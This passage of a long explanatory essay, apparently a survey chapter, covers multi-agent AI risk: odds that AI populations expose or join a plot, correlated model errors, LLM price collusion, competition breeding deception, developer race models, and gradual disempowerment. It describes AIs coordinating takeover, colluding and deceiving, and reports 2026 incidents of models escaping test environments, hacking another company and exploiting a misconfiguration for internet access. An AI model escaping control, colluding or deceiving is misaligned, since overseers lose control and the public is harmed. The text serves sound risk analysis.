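| 1,000, independent | almost 100% | almost 100% |
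| Any number of identical copies | 20% | 1% |

A large and varied population of AIs is therefore very likely to include both an informer and a troublemaker. Identical copies are less likely to include a troublemaker, but if one copy misbehaves, they all do, so no copy is left to stop them.

Partial independence gives results in between. If there is an even chance that the ten AIs share a flaw that makes them act alike, the chance of a report falls from 89% to about 55%. If a plotter needs only three accomplices and approaches no other AIs, the chance of a report is 49%, even if all three decide independently. It would be lower still if the plotter could tell which AIs were least likely to inform. A report helps only if people believe it and can still act on it.

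*The polarity problem*, a draft paper, uses a similar comparison to argue that many AIs would probably be safer than one. If a single superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, humanity's chance of survival is about 10%. If there are many superintelligences and 10% of them are aligned, humanity at least has some powerful allies. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%, but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. Whether many AIs are safer than one therefore depends on the balance between attack and defense. Having many is better if a few aligned AIs can protect people from the rest, and worse if a single misaligned one can do irreparable damage.

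Some evidence suggests that today's models are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Mistakes on test questions are only indirect evidence about whether a model would report a plot. Still, buying AIs from ten companies may provide much less protection than the formula for independent AIs implies.

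Events can also make different AIs act alike. Carlsmith points out that a war or natural disaster could simultaneously improve many AIs' chances of seizing power. If one AI openly rebelled, others might join because they expected it to win, or because its defeat would leave them worse off. They wouldn't need to agree beforehand, so cutting off communication between them wouldn't prevent this.

### Failures that need more than one agent

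Some failures can't happen in a world with a single AI, and they need neither a plot nor a takeover attempt. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early classification:

- Accidental steering: agents together push a system past a limit that none would have crossed alone. For example, fishing fleets in separate regions may each take a seemingly safe catch and together cause the fish population to collapse.
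- Coordination failure: agents get in one another's way even though their goals are compatible, as when scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done.
- Adversarial optimization: one agent exploits gaps in another's understanding, as when a trader makes trades designed to lure others into buying.
- Input spoofing and filtering: one agent gives another false evidence or hides true evidence, for example by posting fake reviews.
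- Goal co-option: one agent tampers with the computer that another runs on, or with its rewards or output.

Even very simple programs can fail in this way. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found that two sellers' pricing programs had raised the price of a biology book on Amazon to more than $20 million. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a price of $100 reaches $20 million in a little over 50 rounds. Either program would have been harmless if its competitor's price had stayed fixed.

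Manheim thought such failures had been only minimally disruptive by 2019 but would get worse as systems became more sophisticated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goals may miscoordinate, agents with partly opposed goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete. Because collusion is a form of cooperation, making AIs better at cooperating could reduce the first two risks but increase the third.

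In experiments, AI agents have colluded without any agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices but couldn't communicate, and their instructions told them to seek long-run profit without mentioning collusion. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high those prices were. Restricting communication, one of Drexler's remedies, didn't prevent collusion here because the agents met repeatedly and could respond to each other's prices.

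Competition can do harm too. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The gains came with more dishonesty:

| Simulated setting | Gain from training | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
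| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Other language models played the audience, so the size of the effect on real people is uncertain. The agents in both experiments were far less capable than those in the takeover arguments, but the experiments show how agents can harm third parties while doing what their owners rewarded.

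The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes this possibility much further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In one of his stories, companies automate their management and trade mostly with one another, until the network is too fast and complex for people to oversee. It keeps growing and eventually uses up things people need to survive, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No AI in the story plans a takeover, and replacing any one company would make little difference because another would fill its role.

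One objection is that an AI that served its owner would warn them that they were about to run out of air. But a warning helps only if the owner can act on it, and an owner who slows down alone may lose business to the others. Aligning each AI with its owner doesn't settle conflicts between owners. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. If a large population is divided evenly among five mutually exclusive goals, that probability is about 80%, even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants. This is close to a worst case, because real goals are seldom completely incompatible.

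Allowing for many AIs therefore changes the conclusion that one misaligned AI will take over the world. This could still happen if a single project pulls ahead very quickly. Otherwise, the greater danger is that several AIs take power together, fail in the same way at the same time, or do harm that none would have done alone. Having many AIs protects people only to the extent that the AIs have different flaws and have reason to expose one another.

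## Races between developers who cannot make agreements

How carefully developers work partly determines whether AI systems share dangerous flaws and whether anyone finds those flaws in time. Careful work takes time, so a developer that expects a rival to finish first may take less care. According to a common argument, this pressure leads every developer to neglect safety, even though they would all prefer a race in which everyone was careful.

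### Safety as a handicap

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument into a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

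A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster when e = 1.

μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of full safety. If μ is 10, skimping rarely changes who wins.

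Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1.5, e is 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01/1.5, which is worth 0.0067. The cost is an extra 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, or 0.005. Skimping pays, and the other team reasons the same way. As both skimp, victory becomes less valuable, because the winner may cause a disaster. They reach equilibrium at s = 0.75, where the gain from skimping further equals the cost. In general,

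s = μ/(e × n)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

The chance of disaster is now 25%. Neither team is more likely to win than before, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375. Both would gain from an agreement to keep s at 1, but they cannot enforce one in the model.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, its equilibrium safety is x/(en − e + 1), which is half its capability in this example. Weak teams therefore take the largest risks. If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger comes from close races. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1.5.

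| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With the importance of capability (μ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

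In the paper's model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. But more information does not always increase the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues point this out, but their abstract omits it and states that danger increases the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities.

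### What the model holds fixed

Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with a fixed number of teams and fixed payoffs, in which nobody can make an enforceable agreement. The team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. Armstrong and colleagues call the model simple, list several possible refinements, and suggest that teams could merge, share technology, or agree to move away from a dangerous equilibrium.

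Others tend to repeat only the pessimistic part of the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) introduces it by explaining that firms cut safety to win, which encourages competitors to do the same, and concludes, "Hence, we have a race to the bottom on safety." But in the model, two teams that don't know their capabilities choose complete safety whenever μ is at least 2, even if their enmity is at its maximum.

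A windfall clause changes the payoffs by committing developers to share extraordinarily large profits. Suppose the two teams in the example are rivals only because they want the prize, and the winner has to give the loser a third of it. The loser then gets half as much as the winner, as it would with an enmity of 0.5. The risk of disaster falls from 25% to zero if neither team knows either team's capability, and from 52% to 30% if everything is public. However, it may be hard to make a company pay when it has just built the most powerful technology in the world.

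The number of teams can also change. Merging five teams into two would help in every column of the table, while a prize that attracted new competitors would usually make things worse.

### Small leads and desperate laggards

Luck also matters in real races. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the team with the lower score win some of the time:

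P(team 1 wins) = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety increases a team's chance of winning more.

Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy helps. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners to win if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the reduction in competition is the stronger effect unless decisiveness is high. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than private information when decisiveness (m) was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. The warning about information is therefore weaker than the original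 paper's abstract suggests.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production without proof, and the United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, was a public demonstration to a close rival, and it started the space race. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since nobody knows what either government would have done with different information.

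Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster, which makes the race in their model more dangerous. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it invests less in being cautious. This change is realistic for AI because a developer can cause harm without winning a race or even releasing a model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company.

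In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study a race in which each side can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands it better. They find that a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind uses it despite the risk, and the shared risk then falls if that laggard catches up. Helping the laggard can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

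They also show that safety research can backfire through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each risk has become smaller. For example, suppose a developer can deploy a cautious AI with a 2% risk of disaster and a 50% chance of winning, or a more powerful one with a 30% risk and a 60% chance of winning. If the developer values only a safe victory, the cautious AI is worth 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 and the powerful one 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If safety research then cuts the powerful AI's risk to 10%, that AI is worth 0.54, so the developer switches to it, and the risk from the deployed AI rises from 2% to 10%. Further research that cut the risk to 1% would make everyone safer than at the start. Safety research is most likely to backfire when it makes a dangerous technology just safe enough for a developer to choose it over a safer one.

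### When the race has many rounds

A developer that competes repeatedly can respond to what others did before. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for developers that are either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. Two safe developers can expect 59 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 121.6 if it avoids disaster, and the safe one gets 5.4. Two unsafe developers get 68 each if they avoid disaster.

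If unsafe development ends in disaster less than about 51% of the time, the only equilibrium is for both developers to be unsafe. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. In between, either outcome is stable, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

This also matters in a population of developers who copy whichever approach is doing better. With the same payoffs and a 70% risk of disaster, safe development spreads if more than 40% of developers start out developing safely, and dies out otherwise. If the risk is 55%, the threshold is about 85%.

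Han and colleagues study such a population in *To regulate or not* (2019). Developers share a market in proportion to their speed. Those who skip precautions are faster, but others may find out, and then nobody uses their products. Suppose the speedup is 1.2 times. Against one safe competitor, a developer that skipped precautions would take 1.2/2.2, or 55%, of the market instead of half, and a detection rate above about 8% would wipe out that gain. Against nine safe competitors, the rate would have to exceed 15%. A developer that also hoped to win a large final prize would need a stronger deterrent.

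Han and colleagues conclude that the right policy depends on how soon someone could win. In a short race, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, but regulation helps only under some conditions. In a long race, some risk-taking can benefit society. Regulation therefore weakens the argument only if it targets cases where private and public interests conflict.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a race in which two firms continuously choose their speed, from a complete pause to the maximum. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing (slowing down to let safety research catch up) are both equilibria. Greater danger, more patience and faster safety progress all favor pacing. Faster safety progress does so here, despite the finding that safety research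 can backfire, because it reduces the speed that a cautious firm has to give up. Still, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances at almost the firms' maximum speed.

Rivals may also be able to make agreements that don't need a court to enforce them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard, in return, stays away from one dangerous technology. Each side keeps the deal because it would lose by breaking it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and carries out inspections. Such a deal isn't always possible. When the rewards of leading are high, whether the rivals can make one depends on the size of the gap between them.

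Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, and lose a lot when nobody does. They are also more likely to cooperate if they would lose little by being cautious alone and gain little by exploiting the caution of others. An agreement can therefore succeed by changing what developers expect of one another, even if it doesn't change how much they want to win.

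### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had stopped some training after the July hack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This is roughly the handicap in the market example above, if computing power is what limits a developer's speed.

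Anthropic at first said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

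OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the company has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

So two close rivals slowed down without an enforceable agreement, which the simplest version of the race argument would not predict. But the pauses were short and partial, and they followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies, so the pauses are weak evidence that either company would stop for a year while the other continued.

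The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have both shown interest in slowing down together. Amodei called in September for pacing the frontier, and Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. If pacing is one of two possible equilibria, public statements like these can help, because each company needs a reason to expect restraint from the other.

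In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. One of the measures would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that models divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the whole word equally well. A limit on perplexity per token would therefore restrict Anthropic, which uses more tokens per word, before it restricted OpenAI. Adjusting for the length of the text could remove this problem, but rivals need to agree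 on a measure before they can tell who is breaking the rule.

### Rules that a rival can ignore

An institution needs durable rules and a means of enforcing them. A pause that a company starts and ends by itself has neither. OpenAI's internal rules come closer, since they require models to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The company can enforce these rules on its own staff, but it can also change them, and they don't bind anyone else. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that safety documentation should be required before any major reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as something the company is still working towards. OpenAI plans to develop standards with other developers as a "voluntary effort now, with or without government support".

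Outside evaluators add some independence that a company's own rules lack. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

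In the race models, evaluators make it more likely that others will find out about unsafe work, and they can help rivals confirm that a developer is keeping a promise. Publishing that two developers are almost level could make a decisive race more dangerous, but publishing that both are taking precautions should make it safer. Evaluators can't order a developer to stop, so enforcement depends on how customers, employees and governments react to their reports.

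Self-imposed rules may also not last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A November statement by the Center for AI Safety calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week, and its organizers cite the February decision.

The original race model can show when a unilateral commitment is worth keeping. In the earlier example, two teams have μ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows any capability. If one team credibly commits to complete safety, the other's best response is to raise its own safety from 0.75 to about 0.90, because it is now more likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster. The uncommitted team then wins 56% of the time, and the risk of disaster falls from 25% to about 5%. The committed team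 also benefits, with its expected payoff rising from 0.375 to 0.44.

If μ is 0.1, so that skimping on safety almost entirely decides who wins, the same commitment lowers the risk of disaster from 95% to about 9%. But the committed team then wins less than 1% of the time, and its expected payoff falls from 0.025 to 0.006. A unilateral commitment can thus reduce the danger most in a race where keeping it leaves a team almost no chance of winning. Even in the first case, the committed team would gain by secretly breaking its commitment once the other had become more careful, so someone needs to enforce it.

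The conclusion that competition drives every developer to neglect safety is therefore weaker in an open world. It is still strong when rivals are hostile and the race is close enough for a small lead to decide it. The measures of 2026 do little to change that, because a developer can leave most of them or never join.

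## Institutions that respond and institutions that decay

A developer can abandon a voluntary promise more easily than it can ignore a law. Yet many scenarios about dangerous AI leave out any response by lawmakers or anyone else. For example, a scenario may describe a new model that can break into power grids but faces the same software, police and laws that existed the day before. This combines two closed-world assumptions, that the environment is static and that no new institutions form.

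Once an argument stops treating society as fixed, the obvious possibility is that society notices the danger and adapts, but institutions can also decay. A society that automates its companies and government may become worse at protecting people.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were only gray, partly because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

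The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

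- States can't monitor people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thus states the assumption openly and makes the conclusion depend on it. Without the clause about leaving the default condition, the argument becomes a prediction of doom. Bostrom doesn't make that prediction. He regards even the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks being confident that it is false would be unreasonable.

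The response that could prevent devastation depends on the kind of danger.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | Very effective policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that the enemy can't answer | Global governance |
| Many small harms add up | Much worse global warming | Regulation that every country adopts |
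| A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before anyone tries it |

If mass destruction became easy, it would be especially hard to prevent because a few attackers might be enough to cause it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attack regardless of the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

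Reducing the number of potential attackers would help only a little. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack, and the number of attacks needed to collapse civilization could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers to 500 lowers the chance of collapse only from 100% to 90%, because 500 is nine tenths of the way from 1 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

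Bostrom imagines a surveillance system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, and that a world government could end political progress if a harmful ideology took it over.

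Institutions would also have to respond in time. The Cold War superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom notes that the time between when a danger becomes obvious and when protection must be in place could be short, or even negative. Allowing for an institutional response therefore weakens the case for catastrophe when a danger grows visibly over years, but does little to weaken it if a single publication could let anyone kill millions within days.

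### Adapting to AI that already exists

Efforts to make advanced AI safe mostly try to control which capabilities exist and who can use them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that this gets harder as costs fall. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. They want society to adapt as well, which they define as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

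One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write personalized emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to sensitive files. There are three points at which the company can intervene:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- Defense makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognize such emails and give fewer people access to the files.
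- Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. The company can keep false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen ones.

Expected damage is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. If three new defenses each halve a different factor, the damage falls to an eighth, and a forecast that assumes today's defenses would be eight times too high. But if AI also makes attempts ten times as common, the damage is a quarter higher than before, so whether adaptation is enough depends on how fast the threat grows.

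Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a scenario in which people gradually lose control to AI decision-makers. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles, require human oversight, and remove harmful AI systems from positions of power, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers. They warn that adaptation can be slow, as it was when society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and that some damage may be permanent.

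Their definition makes a closed-world assumption of its own, because it holds the spread of AI fixed. They also argue that better adaptation would make it safer to release models openly. If developers then release more capable models, some of the safety gain disappears, as it does when safety research leads competitors in a race to take more risks.

### Invention, application and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case that society will have time to adapt. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish inventing AI methods, turning those methods into useful applications, and getting people and organizations to adopt the applications. Each happens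 at its own speed, so rapid invention doesn't imply rapid change in the world.

Electricity is their main precedent. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Applications can also lag behind methods. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

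Institutions adopt AI most slowly where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior or outcomes, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests miss. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

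Headline figures can also exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Slow adoption gives institutions time to learn from small failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. The self-driving car company Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, lost its license and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control advanced AI through audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and strict limits on what each system can access. An AI that took instructions too literally would fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

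Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this holds even if AI begins to improve itself, because they think benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

### If adoption is fast

The adaptation argument depends on adoption staying slow. Suppose a regulator needs three years to write a rule, and a new AI product starts with 1% of a market. If its use doubles every year, it has 8% of the market when the rule is finished. If its use doubles every four months, it has the whole market in just over two years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation could come too late if adoption were that fast. They also exclude military AI, where fear of a rival could speed up adoption.

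The history of electricity may not settle how fast AI will spread. An AI agent may be able to rewrite a company's software and reorganize its work, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. The figure for working hours is also old, and AI agents have become far more capable since 2024. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

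The claim that risks arise only from deployment is no longer true, because OpenAI was still testing the models that hacked another company in July 2026. Rules about how hospitals or banks use AI would not have prevented the hack.

Slow adoption can also hurt defenders. A hospital that takes years to approve a diagnostic tool may take just as long to replace insecure software, while criminal gangs can use new tools without waiting for approval.

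The argument's other closed-world assumption is that people will stay in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will mostly ensure this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good for business. But they concede that if a person must approve every decision, the approval becomes a formality or the company loses to a less careful rival. Their case therefore depends on less demanding kinds of oversight. The business reason for oversight also weakens as AI becomes more reliable, even if people have other reasons to want control.

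The reassuring conclusion is weaker if AI can be adopted quickly and control over it can weaken. It remains strongest for civilian uses whose failures are visible, limited in scale and easy to trace to a particular company.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. People influence large institutions through voting and consumer choice, and, less obviously, because those institutions need their work and cooperation to function. Nobody has seen what happens when institutions don't need people, so it is easy to overlook how much this need protects people.

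The economy serves people largely because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labor has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. If AI does most of the work, wages no longer give people this influence over what the economy produces. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose to companies that don't, and rules on wages and working conditions don't apply to AI. People also have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, which makes them easier to replace.

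At first people might hardly notice. Suppose they receive all income today, and their income grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After 30 years they are 81% richer but receive only about a tenth of all income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities, as could happen to Tom, the farmer who rents his land. Kulveit and colleagues say this path assumes no unprecedented redistribution.

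Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another, a harmful ideology may survive without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, as a mild early example. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text could then bring out similar behavior in other companies' models.

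States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If it neglects schools and health care and wages fall by a quarter, it loses 20% of its revenue. If only 5% of its revenue comes from wages and the rest comes from AI companies, the same fall in wages reduces its revenue by just over 1%. Oil states already show how a government can become less responsive when it doesn't rely on its citizens' taxes. AI could also replace the soldiers and police officers who might refuse to suppress a protest.

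### How one failure leads to another

Governments regulate companies and public opinion influences governments, so these institutions might correct each other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence both laws and public attitudes. AI companies that grow rich by replacing workers could do the same, and the weaker rules would make them richer.

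Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them. If it regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains more power over what voters believe. Courts could also stop serving people, and the earlier argument that an AI would pay rent to human landowners assumes that they still do.

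Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and restricting AI ownership of assets. The last proposal conflicts with the idea of giving AIs property rights to keep the peace. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more people give up by observing a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and countries that accept these losses may fall behind those that don't.

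This argument doesn't require any AI to be misaligned, since each could do what its owner asks. But gradual disempowerment could also help a misaligned AI, because a society that had already automated its economy and army would be easier to take over. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors said that this connection was a large part of their interest in the subject and that the paper hadn't developed it very far.

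### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and argues that people would interpret what was happening, organize and fight back. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. Countries also differ, and the European Union's stronger protections for workers might soften the shock there.

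This is a serious gap in the argument, but Jedlička overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues consider protest, regulation and redistribution, and give reasons why each might fail. The historical examples also fit their argument fairly well. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolution often succeeds because soldiers refuse to shoot. People would lose both kinds of leverage if AI could replace workers and soldiers. Even the machine-breakers, whose work employers still needed, often had only a brief direct effect, as Jedlička acknowledges.

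Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while institutions still need people. Jedlička thinks it could begin before very advanced AI exists, because people react to what they expect, as when a rumor of bankruptcy causes a run on a healthy bank. Quiet decline might then give way to open conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost their livelihoods to it. Nobody can predict the outcome of such a conflict, and the evidence that it would happen is mostly historical analogy.

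Another objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI could give people more effective control over their situation. Whether it does depends on whom the AI obeys. If it serves a ministry, officials may approve decisions that no person really made. If it serves a president, it could help turn a republic into a dictatorship. If everyone has an AI that serves them, it could warn them that they are losing influence, but organizations deploy many of the most powerful systems for their own purposes.

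One objection in the same critique is that people might be able to deal with these problems as they emerge. Once an AI takeover or a coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, whereas a gradual loss of influence leaves more time. That is a good reason to consider gradual disempowerment less dangerous than a sudden takeover, provided that people notice the loss while they can still reverse it. Rising living standards could hide the loss, as in the example of people who grow richer while their share of income shrinks.

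### How institutions responded in 2026

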